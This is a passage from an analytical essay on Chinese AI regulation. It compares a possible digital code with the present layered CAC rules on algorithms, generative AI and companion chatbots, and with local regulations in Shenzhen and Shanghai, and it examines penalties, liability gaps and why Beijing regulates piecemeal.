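The example does expose a weakness in a standalone AI law. The platform could set its prices with a simple formula that nobody would call AI, and the customer would be just as badly off. A digital code could cover both the formula and the AI model in the same article, but a short amendment to Article 24 of the privacy law could do the same with much less work.

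### Is digital law a field?

Some legal scholars doubt that digital law is a coherent field to codify. *数字法学真的来了吗?* argues that "digital law" is a vague label for situations in which people use technology, and that it has added no theory of its own. On this view, the problems are essentially technical, and existing legal theory can deal with them after some improvement. A dispute over an online purchase, for example, would still be a contract dispute.

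*领域法学视野下的数字法问题* replies that digital problems often involve several kinds of party, right and legal relationship at once, so it treats digital law as a field that cuts across the traditional branches and works alongside them. He Songwei accepts the need for such work in *领域法学的理论反思与证成* (2025), but warns against declaring a new discipline before it has its own research method. The dispute has continued as the subject has grown. 宋 and 赵 (2024), in *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）*, record the charge that digital law scholars are producing an academic bubble, and Sun Jianwei still reports similar criticism in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學* (2026).

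Legislators can codify a subject without settling the academic dispute over whether it is a discipline, but they need enough common rules to fill a general part. The Civil Code had plenty, because rules on legal capacity, agency and time limits apply to both contracts and property. Data, platforms and AI share some principles, such as transparency and risk assessment, but the safety of a surgical robot has little in common with how a shopping site treats its merchants. The general part of a digital code could therefore be rather short.

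### Would a code keep up?

Yang Dong, a law professor, wrote in China Daily in November 2025 that static legal texts are poorly suited to the digital economy. He wants to combine legal rules with technology that lets regulators trace data flows, and he opposes uniform rules for new subjects such as large AI models. His criticism applies to any AI statute, but it applies more strongly to a code, because changing one part can affect the others.

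The usual answer is to keep the details out of the code, as Ma Yanxin recommends for the administrative code so that it can survive rapid changes in digital government. The legislature can also amend a large statute often, as it has done a dozen times with the Criminal Law of 1997, which Zhou Guangquan already considers a code in substance. Both answers are reasonable, but a code without details would leave companies relying on the lower-ranking rules they have to follow now.

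Unsettled questions about data are a harder problem for a digital code. In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS said the law is weakest in its rules on who owns data, how people trade it and who receives the income. An AI law could leave most of this for later, as some of its drafters proposed, but a full digital code could hardly do so because data would be one of its main subjects.

*数字时代意大利《民法典》功能之观察*, a study of Italy's Civil Code, questions whether a code is the right form for digital law. Italy has dealt with new digital problems mainly through separate statutes, using its Civil Code to fill the gaps they leave and tie them together. The study concludes that separate statutes will inevitably be the core source of digital law in China too. But Italy passed many of its statutes to carry out European Union directives, and China has no such obligation. The study is therefore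 better evidence that separate statutes can work alongside a general code than that China must use them.

Han Xuzhi's objection to dividing AI law into data, algorithms and computing power also applies to a digital code. If the code grouped its duties under data and algorithms, it might have no part that covers a whole finished product, such as a hospital's diagnostic software.

Drafters could avoid this by giving AI its own part, organised around products and services. But that part would effectively be an AI law, and the NPCSC could pass it first, without waiting for agreement on data ownership. China created its Civil Code in much the same way, by combining laws on contracts, property and torts that had been separate for years.

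## The case for continuing with separate rules and local regulations

Since 2022, China has regulated AI by adding narrow rules one at a time, without an AI law or a digital code. Supporters of this approach mostly accept that a national law will come, but think it should come later. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, a law professor at Peking University, argue that a comprehensive law is often too general to solve particular problems because AI carries very different risks in different industries. They want China to write targeted rules first, learn from court cases and local experiments, and pass a national law once the conditions are in place.

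### The layers of the present system

The oldest of these rules are the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. They cover software that selects what people see in news feeds, search results and online shops. Providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations, as the lawyers Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also file the algorithm with the CAC and assess its security.

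Rules on "deep synthesis" followed in January 2023. They cover technology that generates text, voices, images or virtual people, and they extend the filing duty to companies that supply the technology to others. Interim measures on generative AI took effect that August. They require providers to use lawful training data, moderate output and handle complaints, and most public chatbots must be filed under them. By 31 October 2026 companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had separately registered another 955 apps that run on already filed models.

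Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, both with a visible notice and with a hidden tag in the file.

The NPCSC added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in an October 2025 amendment. The new Article 20, which took effect in 2026, promises state support for AI research, training data and computing power (Huanqiu, *新修订的网络安全法今起施行*, 2026). It also calls for ethical norms and closer monitoring of risks. But it gives companies no specific duty, so it does little to raise the legal rank of the CAC's rules.

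The two newest sets of rules date from 2026. In the spring, ten government departments issued ethics review measures that require companies and universities to set up an ethics committee or use an outside one. In July, rules on "human-like interaction services" took effect, covering AI that imitates a person's character and offers continuing emotional contact. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) stresses that the July rules supplement the older rules rather than replace them.

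### A companion chatbot in the present system

Suppose a company trains its own model and launches an app in which adults talk to a virtual partner. Each layer then adds something.

| Layer | What the company must do | Penalty in that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review measures (2026) | Get an ethics committee's approval, probably followed by a review by outside experts | Left to other laws |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Assess security and file the service | Warning or suspension, fines only under other laws |
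| Companion rules (2026) | Send a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office before launch, and another at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health, and possible closure |
| Recommendation algorithm rules (2022) | File the algorithm within ten working days of launch | Up to 100,000 yuan |
| Deep synthesis rules (2023) and labelling measures (2025) | Check users' identities and label the output | Left to other laws |
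| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Nothing specific | None |

After launch, the company must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and it may not stop them from leaving a conversation. It must identify minors, because the rules ban virtual partners for anyone under 18. If a user seems about to attempt suicide, the company must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Regulators review the company's safety report and algorithm filing every year, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the rules (2026). App stores must check the paperwork before they list the app.

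Three of these layers require the company to send documents to internet regulators, and much of the content would overlap. For example, the safety assessment and the generative AI filing both cover training data. Regulators have tried to limit the duplication. Xie and colleagues note that a company can skip the outside experts' ethics review if a filing it has already completed included an ethics check. The CAC also seems to handle companion apps through the generative AI filing, since its notice includes one among the 133 services filed in September and October.

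### Speed, revision and learning

China has issued narrow rules quickly. The CAC published its draft on generative AI in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, and the final version took effect in August. The companion rules took effect less than seven months after their first draft. The AI Law, by contrast, is still unpublished after more than three years.

Supporters also argue that ministries can correct mistakes easily. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment write that the April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures required all training data and output to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars proposed changes in public, companies such as Baidu lobbied in private, and the CAC softened the text. However, this happened before the rules took effect, and the NPCSC also consults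 the public on its bills. Once rules are in force, the CAC has tended to add new ones instead of revising the old, and the generative AI measures still have "interim" in their title after more than three years.

There is better evidence that regulators learned from the separate rules. The 2022 rules created a registry of algorithms, which the CAC later adapted for generative AI. They also gave CAC staff practice in dealing with AI companies and finding out which information was useful. Some provisions failed, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", which Singer and Sheehan consider too vague to enforce. If a national law had come first, legislators might have put the same phrase in a statute.

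Regulators can also enforce rules of this rank on a large scale. A CAC campaign that began in April 2026 targeted unfiled models and missing labels, among other things. In the campaign's first phase, the agency took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. The count is the CAC's own and doesn't show how serious the violations were or whether the products became safer.

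### Shenzhen and Shanghai

Local regulations are supposed to provide another way to learn before legislating. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first two local AI regulations within a month of each other in 2022.

Shenzhen's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, contain 73 articles, of which only ten deal with governance. Most of the rest set out support for the industry, including research funding, land for AI parks, open government data, computing power and insurance for AI products. City agencies must take the lead in using AI.

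Article 44 lets a company run trials of a low-risk product that has no Chinese standard yet, if the product meets advanced international standards and does not affect national security, the public interest or personal safety. Article 66 requires an assessment in advance for high-risk uses. For other uses, the company discloses information beforehand and regulators follow up later.

Shanghai's regulation also separates AI products and services by risk. Those on the city's high-risk list must pass a compliance review, while lower-risk ones are subject to disclosure and later checks. City departments may list minor violations that they will not punish.

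Shenzhen and Shanghai both provided for ethics committees, and Shanghai's is made up of experts. Shenzhen's is supposed to write guidelines, study the effects of AI on privacy and employment, and check whether companies follow ethical norms. But Article 65 assigns the committee's daily work to the city's industry bureau, which is also responsible for developing the AI industry. Because the committee depends on this bureau, it may find it hard to criticise a large local company.

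Shenzhen and Shanghai may have tested provisions for a national law. Shenzhen's legislators described their regulation as a pilot, and the drafters of national proposals cite local practice as a source. Some local provisions closely resemble those proposals. Shanghai's list of high-risk products, for example, looks like an early form of the Model Law's negative list, though similar wording doesn't prove that one came from the other. Wang, Zhu and colleagues are more sceptical, and find that local rules mostly repeat existing provisions and promote industry.

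The texts mostly support the sceptics. Shenzhen bans discrimination and unfair pricing by algorithm, but for punishment it refers to the Civil Code and other national laws. Shanghai's leniency toward minor violations adds little to the national Administrative Penalties Law, which already exempts minor, harmless violations that the offender promptly corrects. A useful test would also produce data, such as how many companies used Article 44 and what went wrong. The regulation requires Shenzhen to report each year on its industrial plan for AI, but not on how well its risk rules work.

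Xiamen and Hangzhou both published draft AI regulations for comment in July 2026, and both drafts, like earlier local rules, aim to promote the industry. Local governments seem to be competing for investment more than experimenting.

Autonomous vehicles are a better example of local learning. In 2022, Shenzhen passed a separate regulation on them covering registration, road use and liability for accidents. Four years later, the NPCSC took up the autonomous vehicle chapter in the draft Road Traffic Safety Law. This sequence fits the idea of testing locally and legislating nationally, although it doesn't prove that the national drafters relied on Shenzhen's experience. The example also favours putting AI rules into the statute for each industry, which would not require an AI law.

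### Low rank, gaps and liability

The penalties for the companion chatbot show the effect of the rules' low rank. The companion rules already set the highest fines that the State Council generally allows in departmental rules. Yet if the company ignored a suicidal user and the user died, the largest fine under these rules would be 200,000 yuan, about $30,000. The privacy law would allow a fine of 50 million yuan if the company seriously misused the same user's chat records. Regulators can also close the service, which would hurt a company much more than the fine, but they have few penalties between the two.

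The State Council could set heavier fines in an administrative regulation, without waiting for an AI law.

Narrow rules also leave gaps. The companion rules exclude work assistants, question-answering services and educational tools that don't offer continuing emotional contact. But people confide in general chatbots too, and a company may not know when someone is using its work assistant as a companion. According to Latham & Watkins, the companion rules, unlike those on generative AI, do not mention foreign providers and probably do not apply to them.

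In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) argue that the rules define anthropomorphic interactive services imprecisely. They want separate duties for the company that runs the app and for those that provide the service indirectly. They also consider the standard for identifying vulnerable people too narrow. The special protections are for minors and the elderly, and Dong and Wang propose taking users' mental condition into account as well. The CAC could correct all of these faults in a second version of the rules, without a statute.

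Duties on AI are also spreading into laws on other subjects. Conventus Law notes that a draft Anti-Cyberbullying Law, which the CAC released in July 2026, includes duties on AI content and recommendation algorithms that go beyond online abuse. Duan Zhichao, Wang Yuting and colleagues (2026) note in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the CAC has also proposed rules on digital humans. They see the new measures as a coherent set, with ethics review at the base and separate rules for chat, virtual figures and robots. This describes the design fairly, but a small company would still have to find all the rules.

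The most serious gap is in liability to victims. If the user's family sued the company, the Civil Code would normally require them to prove that the company was at fault, which is difficult when the company holds the records and understands the model. Only a statute can reverse that burden of proof, as both scholars' drafts would.

In a November 2026 draft policy, the National Data Administration proposed that a company's compliance with the law and reasonable precautions could be grounds for reducing or removing its liability, according to Yicai's *国家数据局征求意见* (2026). This would help companies more than victims, and courts would not have to follow it because it is a policy document.

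### Why China regulates piecemeal

The foreign scholars Singer and Sheehan attribute Beijing's approach to a cycle between control and growth, in which Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is healthy, as they did between 2020 and 2022, and loosen it when they feel weak. ChatGPT's release coincided with a slowing economy and American restrictions on chip exports, so the government turned to helping companies catch up. They write that China delayed its AI law amid this push.

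The timing only partly fits the theory. The State Council kept the draft AI Law in its plans while China was catching up, and dropped the title only after the Chinese company DeepSeek had restored confidence with a model close to the best American ones. The theory allows for some confusion at that point, because the economy was still weak and the two pressures had begun to conflict. But that means the theory doesn't clearly predict what happened to the law.

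Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that even the rules China has adopted are lenient. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2024, Zhang writes that the generative AI measures and the local regulations offer the public little protection and mainly signal to investors, officials and companies that the state supports AI. Zhang thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over Western rivals, but could leave regulators too far behind to prevent a serious accident.

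Shenzhen's regulation and the low fines fit this description well. The companion rules fit it less well because they ban a whole product for minors and require companies to intervene in a crisis. Zhang wrote before these rules existed, and it is too early to tell how strictly the CAC will enforce them.

Chinese officials do not appear to have publicly given a reason for the delay, so neither explanation rests on an official account. The justice ministry's praise for small-incision lawmaking explains why the government likes narrow rules, but not why the general law is late. Disputes between ministries and unsettled questions about data ownership are plausible causes, but they are also inferences.

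### The stopgap rulebook

In December 2025, MLex's *China prepares stopgap AI rulebook amid caution over broad legislation* (2025) reported that internet regulators were considering temporary AI rules while the full law remained on hold. The public part of the story does not name MLex's source.

No such rulebook has appeared. The nearest match is the CAC's draft revision, published on 3 July 2026, of the general rules on internet information services, which date from 2000. It would expand them from 27 articles to 94 and bring together duties on recommendation algorithms, generative AI and livestreaming, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026). A new section on "intelligent information services" covers labels for AI content, bars providers from forcing users to use AI, and addresses major AI safety risks, according to Yicai's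 summary (2026).

The draft may not be the rulebook MLex had heard about. The CAC's notice (2026) calls this the second public consultation. The first was in January 2021, long before anyone needed a substitute for an AI law. The slow progress also weakens the argument that rules below statute level are always quick to revise. Public comments closed on 2 August, and there was no sign of a final version by early December.

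If the State Council issues the revision, it will outrank the CAC's rules. But Yicai's summary does not mention repealing any of those rules, so the company behind the companion chatbot might face stronger penalties and still have to make just as many filings.
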